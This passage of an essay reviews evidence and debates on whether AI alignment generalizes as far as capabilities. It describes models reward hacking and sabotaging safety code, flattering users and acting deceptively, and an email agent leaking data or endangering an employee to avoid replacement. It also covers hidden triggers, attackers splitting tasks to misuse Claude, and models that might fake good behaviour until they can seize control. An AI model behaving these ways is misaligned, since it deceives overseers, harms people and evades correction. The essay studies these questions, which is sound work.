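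HarmBench measures whether a model goes along with harmful requests, so a general habit of refusing would produce much the same result. A second test suggests that this habit is not the whole explanation. Del Pinal and colleagues had based the good answers on four different ethical outlooks, and each model also picked up opinions typical of the outlook it was trained on. For example, a model trained on a consequentialist's responses to harassment agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules. Some outlooks generalized better than others, and those that did best on familiar requests did not always generalize furthest.

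OpenAI ran the largest test of whether good values spread. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. In a typical test conversation, a user plans to stop taking a benzodiazepine (a sedative) and asks only for calming films. The ordinary model recommended some films, while the model trained on the new conversations first warned that stopping suddenly can cause seizures.

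The model trained on the special conversations did better than a model with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 independent tests of safety and good behaviour, by an average of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. In a stricter version, where all the special conversations were about health, the model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40, a large improvement but still a poor score.

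Jagadeesh and colleagues also measured skills in the same models:

| Test | Ordinary training | With 5% beneficial-trait data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beneficial traits (new conversations) | 0.406 | 0.607 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 0.715 | 0.762 |
| Competition mathematics (HMMT) | 0.662 | 0.710 |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.234 | 0.305 |
| Instruction following | 0.164 | 0.176 |

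The gains in mathematics and instruction following could be chance, but there is no sign that the model lost any skill as its behaviour improved. When the researchers used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness, the improvements in behaviour disappeared, so the reward was responsible. The improved model refused more often, in 24% of the alignment tests compared with 13%, but it still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models had answered.

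This is the best evidence against the acquisition reading, because rewarding good conduct in one field produced good conduct in very different ones. But the average gain was only 3.6 points on the 16 tests built from real user traffic, which implies about 11.5 points on the other 37. The model may therefore have improved more in settings that look like tests. Jagadeesh and colleagues also acknowledge that a coding test and a medical test can both depend on honesty, so the new situations may be more similar to the training ones than they appear.

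It is also hard to predict how training a model on one value will affect its other values. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trained four models on one value at a time, using 49 values from the document that Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (a correlation of 0.05). Similarity between the model's internal activity when it acted on each value was a better predictor (0.45), but still left most of the variation unexplained. They also mention earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories. So training on one good value can strengthen others, but a developer who chooses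 values by their written descriptions does not yet know what else the training will change.

### When training for skills changes values

Researchers studying emergent misalignment mostly trained models on deliberately bad examples. Companies usually train for skills, and Azarbal and colleagues found that such training can also teach bad habits by accident. They trained a small model, Gemma-2b-it, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. In some examples the user asked for the answer, and in others suggested an answer and asked whether it was right. The suggestions were always correct, so the assistant always agreed.

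The model got better at these problems and at a related kind of arithmetic absent from the training examples. It also became more likely to agree with wrong answers, even when it had shown that it knew the right one. This flattery spread to other mathematics and, more weakly, to capital cities and medical advice. If anything, it spread further beyond the training examples than the skill did. As in CoinRun, the training data fit both the intended lesson and a simpler one, so this is small but direct evidence for the acquisition reading.

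Azarbal and colleagues then compared seven ways to keep the benefits of training without the unwanted behaviour. In their other experiment, the goal was to train Qwen3-8B to give bad medical advice but behave well on everything else. The bad advice stood in for any skill a developer might want. They allowed themselves only about 300 examples of good general behaviour. When they added these to the training data, the model learned the examples but still misbehaved elsewhere. Giving the examples much more weight prevented the misbehaviour, but the model then learned its task less well.

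The best method was a KL penalty, which punishes a model for drifting away from its earlier self. A language model gives every possible next word a probability. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL for short, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. With P for the original model and Q for the model in training, a common form is

KL = sum over all words of P(word) × ln(P(word) / Q(word))

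Suppose the original model assigns a probability of 0.9 to an honest continuation and 0.1 to a flattering one, with no other continuations possible. If training shifts these to 0.85 and 0.15, the divergence is about 0.01, but if it shifts them to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37. Azarbal and colleagues calculated the penalty only on the examples of good behaviour, and the model had to keep it low while learning the task. The model could therefore change its answers about medicine freely but was penalized for changing elsewhere. Ordinary examples show one good answer to each prompt, whereas the penalty preserves the model's whole range of answers.

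Even with the penalty, some tradeoff remained between learning the task and behaving well, though longer training reduced it. Protection also depended on having examples close to the problem. In the arithmetic experiment, only examples about common divisors stopped the flattery on common divisors. Its results varied a lot from run to run, and both models were small. The experiments suggest that developers can often preserve good behaviour during further training if they know roughly where it is likely to fail.

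Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a more realistic version of the problem in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They looked at reward hacking, which is scoring well on the training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the task. They then trained it on programming tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these cheats would work on them.

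At about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on the code of a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Further safety training on ordinary chats made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved on some agentic tasks. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear.

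This experiment fits the transition reading better than the others do, because alignment got worse during training meant to improve skills. But the cause was a faulty reward, and the model did not have to become much more capable first. The remedy also suggests that cheating did little harm to the model's other behaviour unless the model learned it as something forbidden.

Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute using four open models. When the prompt described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, all four still learned to cheat. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The worst model trained on documents alone framed an innocent colleague in 65% of one set of tests, but misbehaved in at most 5.5% of cases in each of the other sets.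 A comparison model with no chance to cheat also drifted slightly towards bad behaviour. In one setting, GPT-OSS-120B became better behaved. Training on the documents made two models behave worse before they had done any programming tasks. Cheating evidently worsens a model's other behaviour only in some cases.

### Whether good training lasts

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) controlled which values two models picked up from the same examples by first training them on different documents. One model's documents explained certain cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the other's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then trained both models on identical conversations about cheese. The first model went on to prefer affordable art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

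The same method reduced a serious kind of misbehaviour. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it, and could leak data or endanger an employee to prevent this. The researchers gave models documents explaining why an AI should not cling to its own survival, then trained them on short, ordinary conversations. The rate of misbehaviour fell from 68% to 5% for one model and from 54% to 7% for another. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, but without the documents, reduced the rates only to 48% and 14%.

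Lessons from simple chats therefore carried over to long tasks with a real temptation. The original rates of 68% and 54% are the default one would expect on the acquisition reading, and the improvement shows that this default can change. However, the researchers wrote the documents with self-preservation in mind and then tested for it, so the result does not show how the models would handle a temptation that nobody had anticipated.

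Good values also have to last through later training, and the evidence on whether they do is conflicting. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models whose early training contained different kinds of writing about AI. The model trained on more writing about well-behaved AI behaved better at first, but narrow training on bad advice made all four misaligned.

Jagadeesh and colleagues were more successful. They trained both their improved model and a version from before any reinforcement learning to give bad medical advice. On three broad tests of alignment, the early version's scores fell by an average of 0.36 and the improved model's by only 0.10. Both became much worse at medicine. But the early version had none of the reinforcement learning, so a large amount of ordinary training might have provided the same protection.

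Both of these experiments used deliberately harmful training. Long training for skills, such as solving hard problems by trial and error, matters more for the claim. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists as an open question whether alignment survives such training. There is some early evidence that it can. Anthropic researchers found that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour had benefits that partly lasted through later reinforcement learning.

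### Released and withheld models

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's capability by the length of the tasks it completes half the time, counted in hours of skilled human work. In March 2025, the best models could complete tasks that take skilled people about an hour. In November 2026, METR reported that public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours on a new and harder set, and that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months.

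OpenAI published its own tests of GPT-5's behaviour in the model's system card in August 2025. The card reported signs of deception in 2.1% of GPT-5's responses, compared with 4.8% for o3, released four months earlier. Over the same period, METR's estimate of the length of tasks the models could complete rose from about an hour and a half to a little over two hours, so deception fell by a larger factor than task length grew. Scores on the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues test improved from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5, although openness to correction remained a weak point.

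That is encouraging, but it does not quite show that alignment has kept pace. System cards usually report how often a model misbehaves per response or per test scenario, and a longer task gives it more opportunities to misbehave. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of doing something seriously wrong in each hour of work, and that the hours are independent. It has a 99% chance of finishing a one-hour task without a lapse, but only about a 76% chance (0.99^27) of finishing a 27-hour task without one. Keeping the risk per task at 1% would require the hourly rate to fall to about 0.04%, so alignment measured per hour has to improve roughly as fast as tasks get longer.

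Alignment does not always improve from one model to the next. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

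The case counts against the hope that good behaviour comes automatically with capability. It is weaker evidence for the transition reading, because a mistake in the training data or the rewards could have had the same effect, as in Anthropic's experiment. The developer also noticed the failure before release and held the model back, which is what people who expect gradual progress think should happen.

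What the release of GPT-6.2 Astra shows depends on how OpenAI got the model to pass its tests. Suppose that half of all new models have good values and always pass, and that a fifth of the others pass too. A model that passes then has an 83% chance of having good values. If developers respond to each failure by training away whatever the tests detected, more of the bad models will pass. Once three-fifths of them do, the chance falls to about 63%, though the test results look the same. If developers instead find and remove the cause of each failure, more of the new models will have good values, and passing will be stronger evidence of them.

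### Situations that nobody has tested

Clean results can support fairly strong conclusions about situations like those tested. If a model behaves well in all of n independent trials, its true failure rate in such situations is probably below 3/n, so 800 clean answers suggest a rate under about 0.4%. This bound doesn't apply to other situations, and the failure rate can be much higher even in ones that look almost the same.

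In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of recipes in which fish dishes contained poison and all the others were safe. When the fish dishes made up 20% of the data, the model gave no misaligned answers to the eight standard questions, each asked 100 times. It also matched the original model on a test of truthfulness. But when they changed "road trip" to "fishing trip" in the prompt "I feel bored on a road trip", 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, including some that had nothing to do with poisoned food.

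Dubiński and colleagues found the same pattern with insecure code. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good chats gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they asked it to write its answers in the format of a programming template, the rate was 25%. Training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour after the bad training hid the problem from the standard tests but did not remove it. The researchers could find these triggers because they had chosen the bad data. A company with a few bad examples somewhere in an enormous dataset would not know which words to try.

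Most tests are also close to what a model has already seen. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares them to testing a fork-recognition system on a new fork similar to those it was trained on. A wooden fork with two tines, seen from below through a glass table, would be a much harder test. Going from answering questions in a chat to running a large part of the economy would be an even bigger change.

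Well-behaved models can also become parts of a harmful system. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) describes hackers who broke an espionage campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks and told Claude that it was helping a security firm test its defences. Claude did the tasks without being able to see their purpose. Testing each model by itself would probably not have revealed the problem.

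The situations that matter most for the transition reading are the hardest to test. A capable model may recognize that a test of whether it would seize control is staged, just as it may with training examples about seizing control. If it does, its good behaviour could reflect either good values or a decision to wait for a real opportunity. Experiments on today's models can make one of these explanations more plausible, for example by showing that good behaviour persists when models believe a situation is real. But they cannot directly show what a much more capable model would do with options that no existing model has.

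## Debates that turned on the claim before anyone stated it

Experiments on current models cannot settle how a much more capable model would behave, so people who argue about its danger have to make assumptions about its behavior. Sometimes they assume the claim or its reverse without saying so. To find the assumption in a debate, you can write down the official question, then note who first relies on the claim, where they do so, and whether they argue for it. This also requires checking that the claim is a crux, because people can disagree about it in passing while arguing about something else.

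### Whether GPT-4 was good news

Matthew Barnett asked in 2023 whether people at MIRI should become more hopeful because GPT-4 followed instructions sensibly and gave reasonable answers to moral questions. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, he distinguished between an AI that understands human values, one that can tell its developers how good an outcome would be, and one that cares about human values. He agreed that MIRI had never expected understanding to be the hard part, and he did not argue that GPT-4 cared. But he thought MIRI had expected it to be hard to get reliable judgements of outcomes from a machine, and GPT-4 seemed well on the way to providing them.

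One of Barnett's examples was a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room because the order left out everything else that Mickey wanted. Soares called this "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI. Barnett did not expect language models to make such mistakes and concluded that people at MIRI should probably see alignment as easier than they had before.

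Much of the discussion was about what MIRI had said, and the record gives some support to both sides. Barnett quoted a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting human preferences would be "no easy task". Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, has quoted what seems to be the same paper to show that MIRI was already worried about machines that understand their designers' intentions but do not act on them. MIRI could easily have had that worry and also thought that extracting preferences would be hard.

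Yudkowsky replied that he had only ever been talking about an AI's preferences. He wrote that getting human values into an AI's predictions helps about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone building a perpetual motion machine. He did not explain in that reply why preferences should be the hard part. Another commenter asked why, and someone, apparently Bensinger, finally stated the claim in response.

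The answer was that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. An AI that reasons badly about astrophysics will probably reason badly about economics too, while a less moral AI may be just as good at both. This is the feedback argument, and it supports the acquisition reading.

1a3orn, a pseudonymous commenter, objected that designers choose what lowers an AI's training score, so if half of the training examples reward the AI for doing the right thing, bad preferences should lower its score as much as false beliefs do. 1a3orn also guessed at two replies a pessimist might give. The first was that people would lose the ability to give feedback on an advanced AI's reasoning, for a reason 1a3orn could not supply and marked with a row of question marks. The second was that solving complex problems takes an AI outside its training data, where at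 some point it is bound to want something people don't. So 1a3orn, the sceptic in this exchange, was the one who put the claim in terms of generalization.

The reply used a different example, an AI that is meant to be good at many things, including Atari games, and to want as much diamond in the universe as possible. It gave three reasons why reality would not correct the AI's goal:

- An AI that really wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamond is the best way to get there, scores as well as one that wants diamond.
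- Whatever makes the AI better at one Atari game tends to help with other games, but does not make it care more about diamond.
- An AI with half of the capabilities it needs will tend to want the rest, but an AI that has learned to like carbon atoms is under no extra pressure to like diamond in particular.

1a3orn rejected the last point, arguing that training does push a half-learned value towards the full one. An AI that has learned never to lie, but not that lying to Nazis is acceptable, will lose points for missing the exception, and the corrections become finer as the AI improves. 1a3orn added that an AI gets its "wants" from whatever behaviour its designers reinforce, and that the designers control every adjustment made in training.

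1a3orn is right about flaws that show up in behaviour, but this does not answer the point about pi. If two AIs behave alike on a set of examples, those examples cannot distinguish their goals, however much weight designers give them. On the other hand, the diamond example favours the pessimist, because almost nothing an AI learns from involves caring about diamond, whereas a language model learns from an enormous amount of writing by people who act on human values.

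Elsewhere in the thread, someone summarized Barnett's position as the claim that a developer can now specify human values in a few words, by writing code that asks GPT what is good. Barnett called the summary reasonably accurate. A sceptic answered that code can also dial a random phone number and ask whoever picks up. Others thought the comparison unfair, since a person on the phone is slower than the AI and lacks context, while a language model could be part of the AI and share all the AI's knowledge. Nobody disputes that an AI could get good advice this way, but the pessimists doubt that it would want to follow it.

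Another commenter asked how Yudkowsky could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and has none of its own. One person replied that a complete simulation of a human brain would convince them that a machine cared about something, and that an AI probably has to be at least roughly as capable as a human to have preferences. On that view, GPT-4 behaved well without having good values, so its behaviour could not show whether alignment, in the sense of good values, generalizes.

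The claim is a crux for part of this debate. If Bensinger came to believe that training shapes preferences as reliably as beliefs, a model that understands human values well would be excellent news to him. He has said he would be much more hopeful if there were a way to use the early arrival of language skills to "take a big bite out of the central problem." But much of the debate was about what MIRI wrote in 2016, which does not depend on whether the claim is true.

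A later reviewer thought the post had asked perhaps the most important question in the field, but that the discussion "essentially failed to make progress". This reviewer blamed Barnett's confrontational tone, and another blamed defensive replies. Barnett thought he had worded the post carelessly. The choice of question probably contributed too, because people debating who said what have little reason to explain their beliefs.

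The newsletter *AI 33 Cool New Interpretability Paper*, which linked to Barnett's post, drew an exchange about a related question. One reader quoted a passage whose writer asked why an AI trained to maximize some goal would not instead maximize whatever the training feedback actually rewards, which always differs at least slightly from that goal. The writer called this "the most important crux" and admitted to not understanding the other perspective. The reader answered that people don't always chase their own reward signal and that neural networks don't always overfit, or learn their training data too literally. The worry here is about an AI that wants exactly what the feedback rewards, whereas the AI that calculates pi wants something unrelated to the feedback. People can therefore agree that training will miss the intended values and still disagree about what it will produce.

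### A slogan deleted from a dialogue

Also in 2023, Zack Davis published an invented debate between Simplicia, an optimist, and Doomimir, a pessimist, about what the success of language models implies for alignment. Simplicia argued that these models reflect human common sense, and that they stop being useful when they stop imitating people. For instance, a model that has only learned to continue text can get stuck repeating the same phrase.

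Doomimir replied that this illustrates why alignment is hard, because good results near the training data do not mean the AI has adopted your preferences, and results further from that data look like garbage. In the first version, Doomimir then added that capabilities generalize further than alignment.

A commenter offered to bet that Yudkowsky and Soares would not bring up this "fact" in such a context, and doubted that anyone close to understanding it would. When someone disputed that it was a fact and asked for a clear explanation, the commenter said they did not know of one likely to change that person's mind. They said some people had understood the idea from Soares's post on the sharp left turn, but most of the people they had talked to had not. Davis deleted the phrase and kept the rest of the line.

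The commenter was right about the example. A model that repeats itself endlessly has lost its skill along with its good behaviour, but the claim predicts that the skill survives. Simplicia had just made nearly the same observation. If anything, the repetition counts slightly against the claim. However, the edit also removed the line's only comparison of skills with values. Doomimir still expects good behaviour to fail in unfamiliar situations, but the line doesn't explain why an AI would remain competent enough there to be dangerous.

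The claim is a crux for the two characters because Doomimir would have to find the models encouraging if he thought their good behaviour would generalize as far as their skills. But an invented debate is weaker evidence about how people argue, because one person writes both sides and can include only the premises he has noticed. A commenter on *The Standard Analogy*, a later dialogue with the same characters, complained that Simplicia was missing the "upstream generator of disagreements" between more and less pessimistic researchers.

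### Each generation of AI controlling the next

In a 2023 essay, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued that AI is easy to control. They thought human values must be fairly simple, because children learn them within a few years. They expected an AI that learned morality early to want to stay moral as it became more powerful. They also argued that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next, apparently without limit.

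This last argument requires alignment to carry over at every step. If each step has an independent 99% chance of success, the chance that 50 in a row succeed is 0.99^50, or about 61%. With a 95% chance at each step, it falls to about 8%. Belrose and Pope could answer that help from earlier AIs makes later steps more likely to succeed.

Mikhail Samin, who advocates a moratorium on advanced AI, replied that the step past roughly human level is different from all the others. He expected developers to have little trouble shaping the behaviour of AIs below that level, so their success so far did not surprise him. Above it, he thought, only a superhuman AI could oversee another one, and making the overseer safe would be as hard as the original problem. Like the pessimist in the earlier invented example, Samin would therefore barely change his estimate when test results improve.

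He did give a reason for expecting alignment to fail at that step. A weak model behaves well because of a messy collection of habits. As training makes the model better at general planning, it installs new machinery, and the old habits do not influence what that machinery aims at. Training also puts no pressure on the model to keep its old aims, since a good planner can score well with a wide range of goals.

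This is the transition reading with a mechanism added, but Samin never used the slogan. He mentioned the sharp left turn once, to say that Belrose and Pope did not understand how it works. He gave no evidence that training replaces old habits in this way. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, preferences from early training survived later training, although the networks were tiny and nothing like a general planner.

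One commenter put the idea more simply than Samin had, writing that an AI below human level might really have good values but drift away from them as it became more intelligent, without anyone noticing. The same commenter thought the burden of proof lay entirely with people who say alignment is possible. Samin disagreed. He thought anyone predicting that AI will wipe out humanity needs good reasons, since most new technologies have not done so. In his reply to the essay, however, he had asked for an argument that weaker AIs can control stronger ones. Belrose and Pope could just as fairly ask him for evidence that the old habits lose their influence.

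The claim is a crux here, and each side mostly relied on its own answer to it. If Belrose and Pope accepted Samin's answer, they would have to conclude that their chain of helpful AIs breaks where it matters most. Samin would become much more hopeful if he accepted theirs, though perhaps not completely, because he also thinks nobody knows how to specify a goal that is safe for a superintelligence to pursue.

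### The coloured shapes

An analogy in an article defending the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* led to a long dispute. In the analogy, a teal shape represents the behaviour that developers train and test for, and a black shape represents the AI. Many different black shapes fit the teal one about equally well, and most of them are nothing like what the developers intended.

Davis objected that the number of possible shapes means little by itself, because training does not pick among them at random. Suppose the training data are the points (1, 2), (2, 4) and (3, 6). For any number c, the curve

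y = 2x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

passes through all three points, but at x = 4 it gives 8 + 6c. With c = 0 that is 8, and with c = 10 it is 68. Someone who only counts the curves would have no idea what to expect at x = 4, whereas someone who knows that the method prefers simple curves would expect 8. Neural networks also have an inductive bias towards simple solutions. Davis pointed to research in which networks from separate training runs turned out to be much more alike than people might have guessed. If the results of training were really unpredictable, he asked, how could companies be making so much money from it?

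A defender of the analogy, who works at MIRI, thought this was more of a quibble than a crux, because the simplest solution that fits the data may still be one the developers did not intend, and they may not be able to see the pattern it has picked up. Davis did not deny that, but he thought the analogy was a bad argument for a conclusion he largely shared. He thought it quite probable that everyone would die, and he had given the book to two mathematics professors and donated $1,000 to MIRI. He expected the danger to come from AIs training other AIs on data that people cannot check, so that a mistake in the rewards eventually becomes fatal.

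Neither of them mentioned that the analogy applies to skills as much as to values, which is a larger gap. Many possible black shapes would pass a programming test and then fail on every new program, yet trained models write new programs all the time. If the number of shapes were enough to show that good behaviour won't carry over, it would also show that skills won't, and the AI would be useless rather than dangerous. The pessimist needs a reason why training reliably produces real skill but not the intended values. The acquisition reading is the claim that training does this.

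Yudkowsky and Soares have given such reasons elsewhere, so the gap can be filled. The defender came close to doing so when he said Davis's evidence might show that AIs will be efficient, but not that they will be nice. Davis replied that he had not argued that aligning a superintelligence would be easy, and they returned to whether the analogy was valid. So the argument depends on the claim, but the claim was not a crux between them. Davis was already worried, and changing his view of the claim would have changed his conclusion little.

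### How human-like safe motives must be

In his response to the same book, Joe Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic, asked whether an AI with strange, inhuman motives could still be safe. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce such motives and catastrophe to follow. Carlsmith agreed that the motives may well be strange, and that if an AI reshaped the world in pursuit of even slightly wrong goals, the result could be worthless to people. But he thought developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to seize power.

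In Carlsmith's example, one AI cares about honesty and another cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. The second AI is dangerous only if the two concepts differ in a situation where dishonesty would do serious harm. He compared this with image classifiers, which recognize cats in new photographs quite reliably, even though they can be fooled by specially altered pictures that would never fool a person.

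Carlsmith thought the book went too quickly from "this AI will behave strangely in some possible situations" to "this AI will seize power in the situations that matter", and that it lacked any serious discussion of when good behaviour carries over from training to new cases. He also thought that pessimists often treat bad behaviour by current models as evidence and good behaviour as irrelevant. He was therefore the one who identified the claim, in its robustness reading, as the missing step. To isolate that step, he broke the problem into parts. Even if an AI follows instructions on safe tasks and is not pretending, developers still have to know whether it will do the same when it has a dangerous option.

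His comparison with cats leaves out an important difference. An AI with a goal might look for ways to get past the classifier, which a photograph of a cat can't do. Suppose the AI's sense of honesty rejects 99.9% of harmful plans and its mistakes are independent of one another. If the AI considers 100 harmful plans, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. If it becomes more capable and considers 5,000, the chance is over 99%. Its values have not changed, so the transition reading could come true even if nothing corrupts the AI.

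Carlsmith called this problem one of the two biggest obstacles to building AIs that accept correction. He pointed out that it would affect even an AI with perfectly human ideas about honesty, so strange motives are not the cause. He hoped to limit the damage by other means. An AI looks for a way around its restraints only if its desire for power outweighs both its dislike of the methods and its fear of failing. Developers can also restrict its options so few harmful plans would work. He expected this to help most with AIs of intermediate capability, which could then assist with alignment research.

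The claim is a crux for both sides. Carlsmith would have to give up most of this plan if he decided that instruction-following breaks down when dangerous options appear, while skills do not. Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less reason to think that AIs of intermediate capability are too dangerous to use if they decided that instruction-following holds up, though they might still fear the AIs that come after. Carlsmith agrees with more of the pessimists' case than his conclusion might suggest. He called it extremely dangerous to trust that smarter-than-human AIs with strange drives will turn down power.

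### Debates about other things

In late 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, argued at length about the speed of AI progress. Their debate is a useful comparison because it has no obvious connection with the claim. According to Bensinger, Christiano expected progress to be fairly smooth and to become smoother as more money flowed into the field, while Yudkowsky expected it to become choppier. Yudkowsky also thought the eventual outcome was easier to predict than the path to it. He compared this to knowing that people will one day send a probe to the Moon without knowing what rockets will be able to do in five years.

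Yudkowsky and Christiano had trouble finding anything to bet on. Yudkowsky proposed that Christiano list many concrete predictions, so that he could bet against the whole list without having to say which ones would fail. If Christiano gave ten independent predictions a 90% chance each, and Yudkowsky gave each of them 70%, Christiano would see a 74% chance that at least nine come true, and Yudkowsky a 15% chance. They could bet on that even though Yudkowsky had no alternative forecast. They agreed on few bets. One was about when AI would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Turner thought had hardly anything to do with the danger.

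Assuming the opposite of the claim would not have settled this debate, because skills can improve smoothly or in jumps whether or not values keep up. However, a sudden jump in capabilities would make the transition reading of the claim more plausible.

A disagreement between Bensinger and the philosopher Will MacAskill was largely about what MacAskill believed. Bensinger wrote *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in response to MacAskill's critical review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. MacAskill answered that Bensinger had misunderstood his views. He admitted that he had badly worded a sentence about controlling access to computing power, and said that the option to slow AI development later would be extremely valuable. Reversing the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment would not have cleared up that misunderstanding.

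Another participant thought that people at MIRI tend to hear "your argument ignores this objection" as "everything will be fine because of this objection". That habit would also make cruxes harder to identify, because someone who only asks for a better argument can seem to support the opposite claim. Shah was in roughly that position when he debated Yudkowsky.

The claim also played an unstated part in a third debate, over Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposal that the US government lead a project to build superintelligence, partly by using AIs to do alignment research. Bensinger preferred an international pause. He doubted that any AI could be weak enough to be safe and honest but also strong enough to help much with alignment. He also asked how anyone would check its honesty or its answers, perhaps with only weeks to decide. If he thought honesty generalizes as far as research skill, he would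 worry less about the AI itself. But he would probably still object to the time pressure and the difficulty of checking new alignment ideas, so the claim is at most one of several cruxes.

### The debates compared

| Debate | Official question | How the claim came up | Who brought it up | Would reversing it change the conclusion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barnett and MIRI, 2023 | Should GPT-4 make MIRI more hopeful? | Drawn out by a question, then argued | Apparently Bensinger | Yes on whether to be hopeful, no on what MIRI used to say |
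| Davis's dialogue, 2023 | What does the success of language models imply for alignment? | Asserted as a slogan, then deleted | Davis, speaking for his pessimist | Yes |
| Belrose and Pope, and Samin's reply | Is AI easy to control? | Argued briefly in other words; the essay assumed the opposite | Samin | Yes, mostly |
| The coloured shapes | Is the analogy a good argument? | Never stated, though the analogy needs it | Nobody; the defender came close | No, since Davis expected danger anyway |
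| Carlsmith and the book | How human-like must safe motives be? | Drawn out as a missing step | Carlsmith | Yes, mostly |
| Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021 | How smooth will AI progress be? | Did not come up | Nobody | No |
| Bensinger and MacAskill | Was MacAskill's review of the book fair? | Did not come up in MacAskill's answer | Nobody | No |
| Bensinger on Aschenbrenner's plan | Should the US build superintelligence or seek a pause? | Never stated, but partly assumed | Nobody | Partly |

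The last column is a judgement about how people would react, and some of them might disagree with it. Strictly defined, an unstated crux is never stated, and none of these debates fits that definition from beginning to end. In the debates where the claim was clearly a crux, somebody eventually stated it, usually in other words and in reply to someone else. But in the exchange under Cotra's hiring post, the slogan came first, and the explanation came only after a reader asked for it. Soares also stated the problem openly when he judged other people's research plans.

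### How often this happens

Nobody appears to have published a systematic count of how often debates about alignment depend on the claim, or how often they do so without anyone stating it. The debates above cannot be used to estimate either rate, because people interested in the claim tend to notice the debates in which it matters. If it were the crux in 20 out of 200 debates, someone who picked five of those 20 would find it in every debate they looked at, although the true rate would be 10%. The three comparison debates show that some disagreements depend on other things, but they are not a random sample either.

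Searching for the slogan would not help much, because it would find only the debates in which somebody used those words. That would make it seem that people nearly always state the claim. The search would also miss Samin's reply, which makes the argument in different words.

Reading whole debates for hidden premises has the opposite problem, because a determined reader can find the claim nearly anywhere. Almost every argument that advanced AI will be dangerous assumes something about how well good behaviour carries over. That assumption alone does not make the claim a crux. In the argument over the coloured shapes, the analogy depends on the claim, but the two people's disagreement about the analogy did not.

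A better count would choose debates without regard to the claim, such as by taking every post about alignment from one year with at least 50 comments. Two people would read each debate separately and record whether the claim was a crux and whether anyone had stated it. They would have to agree more often than chance predicts. If each answered yes to one of these questions at random for 20% of the debates, they would still agree on it 68% of the time (0.2² + 0.8²). The sample would also have to be fairly large. If they found an unstated crux in 10 of 40 debates, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 38%. They could check their judgements by asking the participants whether accepting the other side's view of the claim would have changed their minds about the debate.

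## What participants say their disagreement rests on

Some participants have listed their own cruxes, and others have tried to identify the belief that separates them from a particular opponent. Several of these accounts include the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment, either as the crux or as a consequence of another belief.

### Answers to a call for cruxes

In the April 2024 LessWrong post *List your AI X-Risk cruxes!*, Aryeh Englander asked readers to name the uncertainties that most affect their estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. To count as a crux, a proposition had to shift a person's estimate by at least 5% depending on whether it was true, and the person had to give it between a 5% and a 95% chance of being true. Englander's six examples included the year in which human-level AI arrives, but not the claim that capabilities generalize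 further than alignment.

This definition is looser than one requiring that a belief move someone most of the way to an opponent's conclusion, but it excludes anything a person is nearly sure of. Someone 97% confident that capabilities generalize further than alignment could not list that belief, even if their whole case depended on it. A call like this is therefore a poor way to learn what the most convinced pessimists and optimists rely on.

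Five people replied with cruxes, and only John David Pressman, who experiments with language models, named the claim directly. Of two who gave similar cruxes, one listed how well alignment through reinforcement learning will generalize, but expected developers to use other methods. A second was slightly less than 90% confident that the strongest models would stay corrigible in the everyday sense, and would become much more worried if that turned out to be false. The remaining two gave different cruxes, such as whether AI agents would soon be useful.

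Pressman thought the truth of the claim depends mainly on how AI becomes generally capable:

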